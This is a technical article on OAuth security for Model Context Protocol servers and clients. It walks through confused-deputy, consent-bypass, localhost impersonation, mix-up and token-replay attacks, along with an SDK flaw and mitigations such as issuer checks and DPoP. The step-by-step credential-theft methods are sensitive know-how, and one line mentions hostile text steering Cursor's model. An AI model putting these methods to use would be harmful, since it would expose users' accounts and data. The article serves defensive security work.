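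A list of permitted redirect addresses would stop that. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports that some live servers accept only `localhost`, approved domains and the URL schemes of known applications (such as `cursor://`). hi120ki's *Weaponize the MCP* recommends restricting what anonymously registered clients may request, for example by withholding permission to change passwords or transfer funds, and watching for redirect addresses outside the user's machine.

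Dynamic registration will remain in use for some time. When Obsidian Security tested 78 MCP authorization servers, only three supported metadata documents.

### The confused deputy attack on proxy servers

Many MCP servers are proxies for an existing service. Obsidian Security tested 660 authorization endpoints and found that only 27 supported dynamic registration. Most companies that want an MCP server therefore cannot point MCP clients at the login service they already have. Instead, the MCP server acts as an authorization server for its clients and registers once with the company's real login service, under a single fixed client ID.

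Each user then goes through two linked logins. The MCP client asks the proxy for access, and the proxy sends the browser to the upstream login service under the proxy's own ID. The upstream service returns a code, which the proxy exchanges for an upstream token. The proxy then creates a separate code and passes it to the client.

Suppose the proxy serves a calendar and uses the ID `calendar-proxy`. The attack in the Model Context Protocol's security guidance then works as follows.

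1. The user connects a genuine assistant. The calendar's login service asks for consent, the user agrees, and the service leaves a cookie in the browser to record consent for `calendar-proxy`.

2. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives a redirect address on the attacker's site.

3. The attacker sends the user a link that starts a login for this new client.

4. The user clicks. The proxy forwards the browser to the calendar's login service, again as `calendar-proxy`.

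5. The login service finds the cookie and skips its consent page. It returns a code to the proxy.

6. The proxy creates its own code for the attacker's client and sends the browser, with the code, to the attacker's site.

7. The attacker exchanges the code for an access token to the proxy, and can use the calendar as that user.

The user clicked once and may have seen only a brief redirect. The login service relied on real consent, but the user had given it for a different client behind the same proxy. The attacker did not steal a password or forge a credential.

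The guidance lists four conditions that must all hold for the attack to work. Removing any one of them stops the attack, though some removals give weaker protection than others.

| Condition | What changes without it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy uses one fixed ID upstream | Consent for one client no longer covers another, so the login service asks again at step 5 | Most upstream services offer no automatic way to register each client |
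| Clients can register dynamically | The attacker cannot get an ID tied to a hostile redirect address at step 2 | Hostile clients from before the change may still be on file |
| The upstream service remembers consent | The user sees a consent page at step 5 | The page names the proxy, which the user has approved before and may approve again |
| The proxy doesn't ask for consent per client | The proxy stops at step 4 and asks about the new client | The user may approve it, or the attacker may find a way round the page |

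The registration condition applies more broadly than its wording suggests. A proxy that accepts a metadata document from any domain also lets an attacker choose the redirect address, because the attacker can publish one. If the proxy has a consent page, that page can at least show the attacker's domain.

MCP's rules focus on per-client consent, the condition that the proxy's operator controls most fully. The proxy must keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check it before sending the browser to the upstream service. Its consent page must show the client's name, the permissions the client requests from that service, and the redirect address. The page must also prevent other sites from embedding it in a frame, where an attacker could disguise the approval button. Cloudflare, which hosts MCP servers for other companies, tells proxy developers to show their own consent dialog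 before sending users upstream.

The proxy must also compare the redirect address in each request with the registered one, character for character and without wildcards. This exact matching stops an attacker who uses a legitimate client's ID with a different address, but not one who registers a client with a hostile address, because that address will match.

### How attackers can get round the consent page

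Obsidian Security found several live servers vulnerable to the attack, reported the flaws in July and August 2025, and says the vendors fixed them in late September. Some of these servers already had a consent page.

Square, a payments company, ran a server at `mcp.squareup.com` that sent users on to Square's ordinary login service. The researchers registered a test client, started a login and approved the consent page themselves. They then copied the address of the redirect to Square's login service instead of following it. A victim who clicked that address skipped the consent page, because the researchers had already completed it. Square's login service remembered the victim's earlier consent for the shared ID, and the code went to the researchers' site. With the resulting token, they could read merchant profiles, transactions and bank account details.

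The proxy had not checked that the browser finishing the login was the one in which somebody had approved the client. The defence is the `state` parameter, a random value that the proxy adds to the upstream request and the login service sends back unchanged. The proxy also stores this value in a cookie or session in the approving user's browser. When a browser returns from the login service, the proxy checks that the returned value matches the stored one. If a victim clicks a copied link, their browser has no matching value, so the proxy refuses to issue a code.

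Under the current guidance, the proxy must delete each value after one use and make it expire quickly, for instance after ten minutes. It must not set the cookie until the user has approved the client. If it set the cookie when the login started, a crafted link could give the victim's browser a valid cookie without any approval.

A site on one subdomain can normally set a cookie for the whole domain, so an attacker who takes over a neglected subdomain could plant their own cookie in the victim's browser and then send the copied link. The values would match because both came from the attacker. Obsidian Security demonstrated this weakness with the MCP server of Wix, a website builder. It simulated the captured subdomain on its own machine, so the test showed that the cookie was unprotected but not that anyone could have attacked Wix's users at the time. Beginning the cookie's name with `__Host-`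 fixes the problem, because browsers then reject the cookie if another subdomain tries to set it.

Square's first fix was to restrict the redirect addresses that new clients could register. Clients registered before the change kept their old addresses, so the attack still worked through them. An auditor should therefore examine stored registrations as well as send a test request to the registration endpoint.

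The four conditions do not cover every variant. Obsidian Security describes another, unnamed server whose proxy had no consent page and whose operator had set the upstream service to trust the proxy without asking the user. The proxy also wrote the client's redirect address into the `state` value, in a form anyone could decode and change. An attacker could skip registration, put a hostile address into the link and wait for the code. Zhou and colleagues found the same mistake in a server for managing projects and database migrations. Closing registration would not have protected either server. The proxy should keep the redirect address in its own storage and send only a random reference upstream.

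### Localhost redirect impersonation

A desktop application receives its authorization code at `localhost` by running a web server on the user's machine for the few seconds of the login. The operating system doesn't reserve that address for the application, and Carleton and Parecki describe how a malicious program on the same machine can exploit this.

1. The malicious program opens the browser at the authorization server and gives `https://desk-assistant.example/oauth/client.json`, the real assistant's metadata address, as its client ID.

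2. It listens on port 3000, the port that the real assistant uses.

3. The user approves, and the browser delivers the code to the malicious program, which exchanges it for a token.

Every check succeeds. The authorization server fetches the genuine document from the genuine domain, the redirect address exactly matches the list, and the user sees the correct name next to the correct hostname. The PKCE and `state` checks also pass because the malicious program generated both the verifier and the `state` value.

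The November 2026 draft of *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* makes step 2 easier for an attacker. The first version (Parecki and Smith, 2025), which MCP 2026-07-28 refers to, calls for an exact match of redirect addresses. The newer draft spells out an exception for addresses on the user's own machine, where applications often pick a random port. A server that applies the exception will send the code to any port on that machine, so the malicious program doesn't have to wait for the usual one to be free.

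Per-client consent, the main defence for proxies, does not help here because the malicious program uses the ID of a client that the user may have already approved. If the authorization server remembers that approval, it may issue the authorization code without showing a consent page. It would be safer for the server to ask again whenever the redirect address is on `localhost`.

The attacker must first get a program onto the user's machine, so Model Context Protocol rates the attack as harder than tricking somebody into clicking a link. The SmartLoader campaign and the fake Postmark package show that people do install such programs, some of them as MCP servers. A program with full access to the machine can often steal stored tokens directly, so it has less need to impersonate another client. Impersonation helps it most when the user has never connected the target account, or when the operating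 system keeps other programs out of the assistant's storage.

This problem also exists without metadata documents, because a malicious program can use dynamic registration to register under the assistant's name with a `localhost` address. Carleton and Parecki consider the risk the same in both cases, but a borrowed metadata address carries the real developer's domain, which can make the impersonation more persuasive. The domain also matters to servers that rank clients by domain. In a mailing-list discussion of redirect safety, Parecki argues that a server that knows a domain to be good can treat the redirect addresses in its document as valid. That reasoning is sound for an address on the developer's own website, but the developer doesn't control `localhost` on somebody else's computer, so a trusted domain is no evidence about the program listening there.

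Authorization servers must display the redirect hostname, and version 2026-07-28 recommends that they also warn users when a client's only redirect addresses are on `localhost`. Both measures help against a hostile website, because the user can notice an unfamiliar domain. They are much weaker against a local impersonator, because the genuine assistant produces the same hostname and warning. People who connect several servers will see the warning each time and probably learn to click past it. Their best clue is a login page that opens when they haven't asked the assistant to connect to anything, but a program posing as a helpful tool can make up a reason for it.

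### Whether attestation would close the gap

Attestation means someone other than the program vouches for it. Model Context Protocol proposes that the developer do this with a signed statement.

1. The developer publishes a set of public keys and keeps the private keys on its own servers.
2. The user signs in to the developer's service from inside the application.
3. The developer's service issues a short-lived signed token that identifies the application.
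4. The application includes this token in the OAuth login.
5. The authorization server verifies the signature with the published key.

A malicious program could still use the developer's metadata address and capture the code, but it could not exchange the code for a token without the developer's signature. The newest draft requires authorization servers that support the method to demand a signature from any client that has declared it. Developers may also list "none" as an alternative, so that the application still works with servers that can't verify signatures. In one of the draft's examples, a server may reject a client that lists both options but omits the signature, though it isn't required to. An auditor should test whether the server rejects such a client, because an impersonator will choose "none".

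The remaining weakness is step 2. According to Model Context Protocol, an attacker would have to break into the developer's service or successfully imitate the application's own login. Carleton and Parecki note that an attacker could instead pass requests on to the genuine signing service. Their caution seems justified, because if the signing service accepts any program the user has signed in to, a malicious program only has to get the user to sign in to that program too.

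The operating system can provide stronger evidence of a client's identity. Apple's DeviceCheck and Google's Play Integrity let a developer's service check that a request comes from a genuine copy of its mobile app. The service could then sign the login. But these services aren't available everywhere, and many MCP clients are desktop applications and command-line tools. Model Context Protocol describes equivalent checks on macOS and Windows as future work. Version 2026-07-28 of the MCP specification lets authorization servers require attestation but doesn't oblige them to.

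Attestation also would not stop attacks in which a genuine client makes a call that the user never wanted. In the WhatsApp demonstration, Cursor was the genuine program, but hostile text steered its model.

The burden would fall mostly on small and independent developers. Hosting a metadata document takes one static file on a website, but signed statements need a service that is always running, a safe place for private keys and some way for users to sign in. Many free command-line tools have none of these. Users can also compile or modify open-source programs, and an operating system that attests only to the developer's official build would reject their versions. The newest draft already acknowledges that metadata documents work less well for clients without a stable public address. It lets an authorization server host the document for developers who are still testing, provided that users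 can tell these clients from others.

If most servers demanded attestation, users could be left to choose among a few assistants from large companies. Carleton and Parecki rejected client certificates (mutual TLS) for a similar reason, since everyone would have to trust some authority that certifies clients. They expect some servers to accept any client and others to admit only those from trusted domains. Model Context Protocol would require signed statements only where `localhost` impersonation is a concern. A payment service has good reason to require signed statements, but narrow permissions and a clear consent page are probably enough for a server that searches public documentation.

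## Sending credentials to the wrong authorization server

In a mix-up attack, a client that uses both an honest authorization server and one the attacker controls sends the user's authorization code from the honest server to the attacker. This can happen even when the client is genuine and the user reads the consent page carefully.

### The attack, message by message

Suppose the user's assistant already reads the company's file store, and logins go through the honest authorization server `auth.example.com`. The user then adds a recipe server owned by an attacker, who also runs an authorization server at `login.attacker.example`.

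1. The client contacts the recipe server, which refuses the request and names `login.attacker.example` as its authorization server.

2. The client fetches the metadata from that address. The issuer in it is `https://login.attacker.example`, as it should be, so the metadata passes the client's check.

3. The client generates a PKCE verifier and opens the browser at the attacker's server. The request contains the challenge, the client ID, the redirect address and a random `state` value.

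4. The attacker's server shows no login page. It redirects the browser to `auth.example.com` with the same challenge, `state` and redirect address, but asks for access to the file store.

5. The user sees the company's genuine login page and approves. The honest server sends the code to the assistant.

6. The client's records link this login to the attacker's server, so it sends the code and the verifier there.

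7. The attacker redeems them at the honest server and receives a token for the user's files.

In step 4 the attacker needs a client ID that the honest server accepts. A client with a metadata document uses the same ID everywhere, so the attacker can copy it. If the honest server allows dynamic registration, the attacker can register the assistant's redirect address there in advance and use the ID it receives. The attack gets harder when the honest server requires a secret that only the real client has, but desktop assistants can't keep one confidential.

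PKCE doesn't help, because the client sends the verifier along with the code. The `resource` parameter doesn't help either. The client names the recipe server, but the attacker writes the request that reaches the honest server and can name the file store instead. The file store then accepts the token because it has the correct audience.

The user's only clue is that a recipe server led to the company's login page. That may not seem odd to someone who uses one Google or company account to sign in to many unrelated services.

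MCP clients are especially exposed because they get the addresses of login services from whichever MCP servers the user adds, whereas the developer of an ordinary website chooses the few login services it offers. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* describes a client registered with a dozen authorization servers at once. An attacker who controls any one of them only has to make the client attribute a response to the wrong server, which doesn't require breaking any cryptography.

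### How the issuer check works

RFC 9207, an OAuth standard, has the authorization server include its identifier, `iss`, in the response that carries the authorization code. Under version 2026-07-28 of the Model Context Protocol, a client that receives an `iss` value must compare it with the previously recorded issuer before redeeming the code.

The draft revision of the Model Context Protocol specification describes the order in more detail. Before opening the browser, the client stores the issuer from the validated metadata in the same record as the PKCE verifier and the `state` value for that login. In the recipe example, the client would record `https://login.attacker.example`. The response in step 5 would contain `https://auth.example.com`, so the client would stop before step 6. The attacker cannot change the issuer in the response because the honest server sends it directly to the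 assistant's redirect address.

The check also covers error responses. If the issuer doesn't match, the client must not display the error text or its link, since an attacker could use either to mislead the user.

The two values must match character for character. Before comparing them, the client must not change the case of the hostname, remove a default port or a trailing slash, or normalise percent-encoded characters. Some login providers host many customers on one domain and distinguish them only by path, so nothing guarantees that `https://auth.example.com/tenant1` and `https://auth.example.com/tenant1/` belong to the same customer. Exact comparison treats them as different. It also breaks logins at legitimate servers that write their own name inconsistently, and according to the Model Context Protocol, clients that start validating metadata properly may expose such mistakes.

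### When the authorization server sends no issuer

Version 2026-07-28 recommends but does not require that authorization servers send `iss`. Servers that send it must advertise this in their metadata, and the client's response depends on whether `iss` is present and whether the metadata advertises it.

| Metadata advertises `iss` | Response contains `iss` | What the client does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compares it with the recorded issuer and stops if they differ |
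| Yes | No | Rejects the response |
| No | Yes | Compares it anyway |
| No | No | Continues with the login |

The advertisement does not protect the user in the recipe example, because the client reads it from the metadata of the server it recorded. The attacker controls that server and can leave the advertisement out. If the honest server then sends no `iss`, the client continues and sends the code to the attacker. The user's safety therefore depends on whether the honest server sends `iss`, which the client cannot know in advance. The advertisement helps in the opposite case, when a login begins at an honest server that advertises `iss` and a response arrives without one.

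The draft revision expects a later version to make sending `iss` mandatory. On 31 July 2026, three days after the new version came out, the gateway vendor Zuplo compared a range of clients and reported that only version 2.0.0 of the official Python software development kit (SDK) validated `iss` (*MCP Python SDK 2.0.0*). Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 1.29.0* reports that version 1.29.0 of the older 1.x line, which many libraries still used, had no such check.

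### Credentials belong to the issuer that gave them

An attacker may also want the credentials that identify the client. Suppose a client registers with `auth.example.com` and stores the resulting ID and secret under the address of the MCP server that sent it there. If that MCP server later gets a new owner and points to a different authorization server, the client looks up the old secret by the MCP server's address and sends it to the new authorization server.

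Version 2026-07-28 prevents this by binding client credentials to the authorization server that issued them. Clients must store the credentials under that server's issuer, so when the MCP server points to a different authorization server, the client has no credentials for the new issuer and has to register again.

Separate storage doesn't solve the problem for clients that prove their identity with a signature. Instead of a secret, these clients send a client assertion, a signed statement whose audience field names the intended server. Many OAuth standards allow or encourage clients to fill that field with the address of the token endpoint, where a client exchanges a code for a token. IETF's *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security BCP* (2025) describes an attack in which a hostile server's metadata lists the honest server's token endpoint as its own. The client puts that address in the audience field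 but sends the assertion to another endpoint that the attacker controls, so the attacker obtains an assertion addressed to the honest server.

The attack works only if the client has the same ID and signing key at both servers, which is normally the case with metadata documents. A client avoids the problem if it checks the server's metadata and then puts the issuer's identifier in the audience field, because the attacker's server can't pass the check under the honest server's name.

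### The flaw in the official Python SDK

The issuer check works only if the recorded issuer is authentic, and for a time the official Python SDK did not ensure this. *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (The Hacker News, 29 September 2026) reported the flaw, drawing on the maintainers' advisory, GHSA-qx49-fqc8-xw99, and the work of Cycode, the security firm that found it.

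The SDK handles logins through components called providers. Model Context Protocol's *OAuth clients* explains that a programmer gives the interactive provider the MCP server's address, and the provider "discovers everything else from it". A hostile MCP server therefore controls where the provider starts looking for a login service.

The SDK had two ways to find an MCP server's authorization server. The modern one uses protected resource metadata, a document in which the MCP server names its authorization server. The fallback came from older rules, which allowed the authorization server to be on the MCP server's own domain. Descope notes that those rules also gave it default addresses, `/authorize`, `/token` and `/register`, which the June 2025 revision removed. The project's release notes, reproduced in Releasebot's *MCP Python SDK Updates & Release Notes* (2026), show that the 2.x line had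 checked the issuer on the modern path from the start but not on the fallback. A hostile server could therefore make the SDK use the unchecked path by not publishing protected resource metadata.

1. The client finds no protected resource metadata and asks the hostile server's own domain for authorization server metadata.

2. The metadata names `https://auth.example.com` as the issuer and gives that service's real login address, but the token endpoint belongs to the attacker.

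3. The client opens the browser directly at the genuine login page, and the user approves.

4. The client sends the authorization code, the PKCE verifier and its client secret to the attacker, who can exchange them for a token at the real service.

The login page was genuine because only the address for the last step was false, and the user never sees that address. Comparing `iss` would not have caught the theft either, because the client had recorded the honest issuer from the false metadata, and the response came back with that same issuer. So version 2.0.0, the only entry that passed Zuplo's check, was still vulnerable.

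The `resource` parameter might have stopped some of these logins. The client named the hostile MCP server in its request to the honest authorization server, which could have refused if it accepted only resources it knew. But MCP requires clients to send the parameter even to authorization servers that don't support it, so a client can't rely on the server to check it.

The weakness was public before the fix. *MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass* described how a hostile server could combine a real login page with a false token endpoint. Belt had reported this to Anthropic, which confirmed the analysis but closed the report as a duplicate. Belt's demonstration captured the credentials on a test server without redeeming them at a real login service. The attacker in that demonstration had issued the client secret, so capturing it gained nothing. Cycode completed the exchange in a test and says the resulting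 token carried all the application's permissions. The flaw is most serious for applications that already hold credentials from a real login service.

Belt proposed that clients also require every endpoint to share the issuer's domain. That would block the false token endpoint, but it would also block legitimate providers such as Google, which signs users in at `accounts.google.com` and exchanges codes at `oauth2.googleapis.com`. A smaller problem is that Belt's sample code ignores trailing slashes when comparing issuers, although the specification requires an exact match.

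### Which applications the flaw affects

The flaw affects versions 1.9.1 through 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 through 2.1.1. An application is at risk if it uses one of the SDK's OAuth providers over HTTP, holds credentials for a real login service, and can connect to an MCP server that the application's operator doesn't fully control. The flaw does not affect MCP servers built with the SDK, local stdio clients, or clients that attach their own tokens.

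The advisory rates the flaw 6.5 out of 10 for the interactive provider, `OAuthClientProvider`, because somebody has to start the sign-in. The rating rises to 7.5 (high) for `ClientCredentialsOAuthProvider` and `PrivateKeyJWTOAuthProvider`, which log a program in under its own account with nobody present. A stolen client secret works until somebody changes it, unlike a stolen code, which can be exchanged at most once.

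Unattended logins also have no browser step, so the client never receives an authorization response with an `iss` value. The client has to know the right issuer before it starts, and only the operator can supply that information.

The maintainers released the fix in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0, both on 7 September. On either path, an updated client determines which issuer to expect before it fetches any metadata, and it rejects metadata that names a different one. If the request for protected resource metadata fails with a server error or a rate limit, the client stops the login instead of switching to the fallback. It also refuses HTTP redirects to a different domain during login.

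Upgrading alone does not protect the two unattended providers. The programmer must also pass the expected login service in the `issuer=` setting, or the provider will still use whichever one the MCP server specifies. Version 1.30.0 warns about this, but Python hides that type of warning by default. According to Releasebot's copy of the notes, version 3.0 will make the setting compulsory. An older provider, `RFC7523OAuthClientProvider`, has no such setting, so its users have to switch to one of the other two.

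The release notes listed the new checks among changes in behaviour and did not mention a vulnerability. As of 29 September the flaw had no CVE number, so a tool that searches only by CVE would have missed it. An operator who mistook the upgrade for routine maintenance and put it off may have left clients exposed for weeks after the fix was available.

The notes for 1.30.0 also don't mention comparing the `iss` value in login responses. They describe metadata checks and separate storage for each issuer, which stop false metadata but not the recipe attack, where the metadata is consistent. An auditor shouldn't assume that a patched 1.x client resists both attacks.

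Old client registrations have no issuer attached, and upgrading doesn't add one. The Hacker News advises operators to clear stored registrations once after upgrading. If a client may have connected to an untrusted server, its operator should also change the client secret and revoke its tokens at the login service, since upgrading doesn't invalidate stolen credentials.

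## Token replay

An attacker who captures a credential, for example by running a malicious server, still has to find a service that accepts it. Security guides tend to call every such attempt a replay. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, separates token theft from replay but puts replay in the same entry as session hijacking. A control that stops one of the attacks called replay can be useless against another.

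| Attack | What the attacker holds | Check that fails | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen token used at its own server | A valid access token | None | Everything the token permits, until it expires |
| Token accepted by the wrong server | A token for one server, often received by running that server | The other server's audience check | The user's access at the other server |
| Token passthrough | A token for an outside service, or for an MCP server that forwards it | The audience check at the MCP server or at the outside service | A route to the service that avoids its controls and obscures the source |
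| Reused authorization code or refresh token | The code and its PKCE verifier, or the refresh token | The authorization server's check that each works only once | New access tokens |
| Repeated request | A copy of a whole request, including its token | The server's check for duplicates, if it has one | A second run of the same action, such as a payment |

Session identifiers and state handles are not tokens, but some servers wrongly accept them as proof of identity, which creates a similar problem.

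### What a server checks

Under version 2026-07-28, an MCP server that uses authorization has to validate the access token on every request. For a JSON Web Token, the server works through these steps:

1. It looks up the public key of an issuer it already trusts and verifies the signature. If it fetched the key from whatever address the token gave, a forger could name their own issuer and sign with their own key.
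2. It compares the `iss` value with the identifier of the trusted issuer.
3. It checks that `aud` contains its own address.
4. It checks that the time in `exp` has not passed.
5. It checks that `scope` covers the requested operation.

The server responds to an invalid or expired token with HTTP status 401. Even a token that passes every step may not entitle the user to read a particular document, because the `files:read` scope doesn't identify individual files. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the MCP server must also enforce its own local policy.

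Software libraries do not always cover all five steps. According to *Atlas survey* (2026), the official TypeScript SDK passes each token to a verifier that the developer supplies, and the developer must write the audience check there. A developer who forgets it will probably not notice, because legitimate logins still work. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, writes that developers still widely omit this check.

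### One token at two servers

Suppose the company's staff order lunch through an outside MCP server that accepts company logins, and an attacker takes over that server. Under version 2026-07-28, an MCP server can name the scopes it wants when it refuses a request without a token, and the client should then ask for those. The attacker's server asks for `files:read`. A careful authorization server would not grant a lunch service access to files, but this one does, and the user clicks through the consent page. The client then sends the attacker this token:

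```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example.com",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "aud": "https://lunch.example.net/mcp",
  "scope": "files:read",
  "exp": 1791194400
}
```

The attacker tries the token at two of the company's own servers, the file store and an archive of old contracts. Both trust `auth.example.com`, but only the file store checks the token's audience.

| Check | File store | Contract archive |
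|---|---|---|
| Signature | Passes | Passes |
| Issuer | Passes | Passes |
| Audience | Fails: the token names the lunch server | Not performed |
| Expiry | Not reached | Passes |
| Scope | Not reached | Passes |
| Response | Status 401 | The user's contracts |

The archive received a genuine token for a real user with the right scope. The only grounds for rejecting it were in a field the archive did not check.

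If the attacker instead steals a token from the user's laptop that the authorization server issued for the file store, the `aud` value is correct. All five checks pass, and the file store returns the documents to whoever sent the token. Even a perfect audience check therefore only prevents the thief from using the token at other servers.

### How resource indicators set the audience

An audience check relies on the token having the right audience value. During login, clients send a `resource` parameter naming a server, which allows the authorization server to restrict the token to that server. The parameter comes from RFC 8707, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard, and Model Context Protocol has required it since version 2025-06-18.

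The address in the parameter must include the scheme (`https://`) and must not contain a fragment (a part after `#`). Under version 2026-07-28, clients should give the most specific address they can. Suppose a company runs two MCP servers at `https://mcp.example.com/sales` and `https://mcp.example.com/payroll`. If a client names only `https://mcp.example.com`, both servers may accept the resulting token.

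Some authorization servers ignore the parameter and may give every token the same default audience, such as `https://api.example.com`. The MCP servers behind them then have to accept that value or reject everyone. In the lunch example, the file store would let the attacker in even though it checked the audience correctly.

The client cannot tell that this has happened, because the token response doesn't have to identify the server the token is for. *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response* (McGuinness and Hanson, 2026) proposes that the authorization server return the resource with the token, so that the client could discard a token for the wrong resource before sending it anywhere. An earlier version of the draft, *Resource Token Response Parameter* (2025), points out that the user's consent is otherwise the only protection, and that many consent pages do not prominently show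 the resource. The proposal is still a draft, and MCP does not require it.

### Token passthrough

Suppose the contract archive keeps its documents with an outside storage service. To save work, the archive's developer asks clients to obtain a token for that service, and the archive copies the token into its own requests there.

The Model Context Protocol security guidance lists several consequences. The archive may be unable to read the token, so it can't tell clients apart. The storage service may record requests under an identity that doesn't match the program sending them, which makes an incident harder to investigate. If either service relies on the token's audience to limit request rates or monitor traffic, clients can avoid those controls. Someone with a stolen storage token can also use the archive as a proxy to copy data out.

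Passthrough succeeds only when an audience check is missing or too loose. If the token names only the archive or only the storage service as its audience, the other should have refused it, so an auditor who finds a forwarded token can usually tell from its `aud` value which service to examine first. But a token can also list both services, or contain a general audience that both accept.

MCP has forbidden passthrough since version 2025-06-18, so the archive needs its own token for the storage service. It can use token exchange (RFC 8693), presenting the client's token to an authorization server and receiving a new one for the storage service. The new token can name the user as the subject and the archive as the party acting for them, so the storage service's records show both.

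### How tokens leak and how long they stay useful

MCP keeps tokens out of web addresses because servers and browsers routinely record those addresses. Tokens also leak through bugs in unrelated software. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, cites as an example Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library that exposed the memory of web servers. A compromised server can collect tokens without a leak because clients send their tokens to it.

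Authorization servers should issue short-lived access tokens, but MCP sets no maximum lifetime. If a theft is equally likely at any point in a token's life L, the stolen token stays valid for L/2 on average. If the thief needs time d before using it, for instance to search a copied log, the chance that it still works is 1 − d/L, and the average usable time, counting expired tokens as zero, is (L − d)²/(2L). Both are zero when d exceeds L. The table uses a d of 30 minutes.

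| Token lifetime | Average time left at theft | Chance it still works 30 minutes later | Average usable time after the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 0% | None |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 50% | 7.5 minutes |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 97.9% | 11.5 hours |
| 30 days | 15 days | 99.9% | 15 days |

Cutting the token lifetime from 24 hours to one hour removes most of the exposure. Five-minute tokens stop anyone who works from old logs, but they require 96 renewals in an eight-hour day instead of eight. They help much less against a script that uses stolen tokens immediately, since at ten calls a second it can make 1,500 calls in two and a half minutes. If a thief has lasting access to the client or the log, the lifetime hardly matters, because the thief gets each new token as it appears.

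Narrow scopes limit the damage in both situations. A token with only the `files:read` scope cannot delete anything. But scopes tend to grow during a long task. When an agent needs another permission, version 2026-07-28 recommends that the client request it along with all the scopes it requested before, which spares the user repeated logins. A token stolen late in the task may therefore let the thief do much more than one stolen at the start.

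These measures help only where people use OAuth tokens. According to the Model Context Protocol roadmap of November 2026, existing servers "lean on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens". An API key often has no expiry date and no audience, so a thief can use it until somebody notices and replaces it.

### Reused codes and refresh tokens

An authorization code should work only once, and PKCE protects a code that leaks without its verifier. Fett and colleagues describe a remaining gap in authorization servers that run as many copies. One copy may accept a code that another has already redeemed if the record of that redemption has not yet reached it. An attacker with both the code and the verifier can use this delay to obtain a second token.

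Refresh tokens are more valuable to a thief than access tokens, and MCP's main defence for public clients is rotation. Suppose a thief copies refresh token R1 from a desktop assistant.

1. The thief redeems R1 first and receives an access token and a new refresh token, R2. The authorization server retires R1.
2. The real assistant later tries to renew its own access with R1.
3. The authorization server recognises a retired token. It can't tell which party is the thief, so under OAuth 2.1 it revokes R2 as well.
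4. The user has to log in again, and the thief can no longer renew.

If the real assistant redeems R1 first, the thief's attempt triggers the same response. Rotation detects theft only when both parties use the token, so the thief can keep renewing access if the user has stopped using the assistant. Even after revocation, the thief's last access token may work until it expires, because a server that validates tokens locally does not check whether they have been revoked. An honest client can also trigger revocation if it loses the response containing R2 and tries R1 again.

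Clients that can keep a secret have less need for refresh token rotation, because the authorization server requires their own credentials along with the refresh token. They are still at risk if an attacker also obtains the client secret, as in the Python SDK flaw.

The US National Security Agency's May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, criticises MCP for leaving token refresh, revocation and reuse control unspecified. That is too sweeping for protocol version 2026-07-28, which requires refresh token rotation for public clients. The criticism still holds for expiry, because the protocol only recommends short token lifetimes, and for revocation, which it leaves to the authorization server.

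### Tying a token to a key

A sender-constrained token works only for a client that can prove it holds a particular private key. With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the client proves this with signatures in HTTP headers.

1. The client generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key, preferably in storage from which no program can export it.

2. When it exchanges an authorization code for a token, it attaches a proof, which is a small JSON Web Token that contains the public key and that the client signs with the private key.

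3. The authorization server verifies the proof and records a hash of the public key in the access token. If it issues a refresh token to a public client, it ties that to the key too.

4. For each request to the MCP server, the client signs a new proof. It sends the access token in the `Authorization` header with the label `DPoP` in place of `Bearer`.

5. The MCP server verifies the proof's signature and checks that the key matches the hash in the token. It also checks that the proof is recent and was made for this request's address and method and for this token. Then it validates the token in the usual way.

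For a call to the file store, the payload of the proof might be:

```json
{
  "jti": "c71e-40b9-a2d8",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://files.example.com/mcp",
  "iat": 1791192600,
  "ath": "Vb1xQ0pN..."
}
```

`jti` is a unique identifier for the proof, `htm` is the HTTP method, `htu` is the address, `iat` is the time of signing, and `ath` is a hash of the access token.

The file store will now reject a token copied from a log. The same protection covers the lunch example, provided the archive enforces DPoP. The attacker's server receives the token and a proof, but the proof contains the lunch server's address, so the archive rejects it. Fett and colleagues consider this more robust than audience restriction, which they say has proved too cumbersome for many deployments.

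Malicious code inside the client can still sign proofs while the client runs, even if it can't extract the key. It can also sign proofs with future dates and export them for later use. The server can block these future-dated proofs by requiring each proof to include a nonce, an unpredictable value that the server recently issued. As a result, the client often has to send its first request twice, once to get the nonce and once to use it.

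The attacker's remaining option is to capture a fresh proof together with the token. DPoP is weaker against this in MCP than in many other services, because the proof doesn't cover the request's body or other headers, and every MCP message to a server is a POST to the same address. A proof that the client signed for a harmless `tools/list` request is therefore also valid for a `tools/call` request. An attacker who can read traffic at a compromised gateway could attach the captured proof to a call of their own choice. The server can prevent this by storing each `jti` for as long as the proof would be valid and rejecting repeats.

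DPoP also doesn't identify the client. The malicious program that poses as a desktop assistant at `localhost` can generate its own keys, start a login and receive a valid token tied to those keys.

Mutual TLS reaches a similar result at the connection level.

1. The client presents a certificate, as well as checking the server's, when it connects to the authorization server.
2. The authorization server records a hash of the client's certificate in the token.
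3. The client presents the same certificate when it connects to the MCP server.
4. The MCP server compares that certificate with the hash.

To use a stolen certificate-bound token, a thief also needs the certificate's private key, and a captured request is useless on another connection. According to Fett and colleagues, TLS-based methods can protect message integrity more strongly than DPoP. But certificates are awkward for browser users, and a gateway that terminates the TLS connection has to pass the client's certificate to the server reliably.

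### Where sender-constrained tokens stand in MCP

WorkOS reports that the social network Bluesky requires DPoP for every authorized request, and that FAPI 2.0, a security profile for open banking, accepts it as one of two methods for sender-constraining tokens. MCP has not yet gone that far. According to WorkOS, MCP recommends sender-constrained tokens as a hardening measure, but its 2026-07-28 authorization rules do not include DPoP among the standards they build on.

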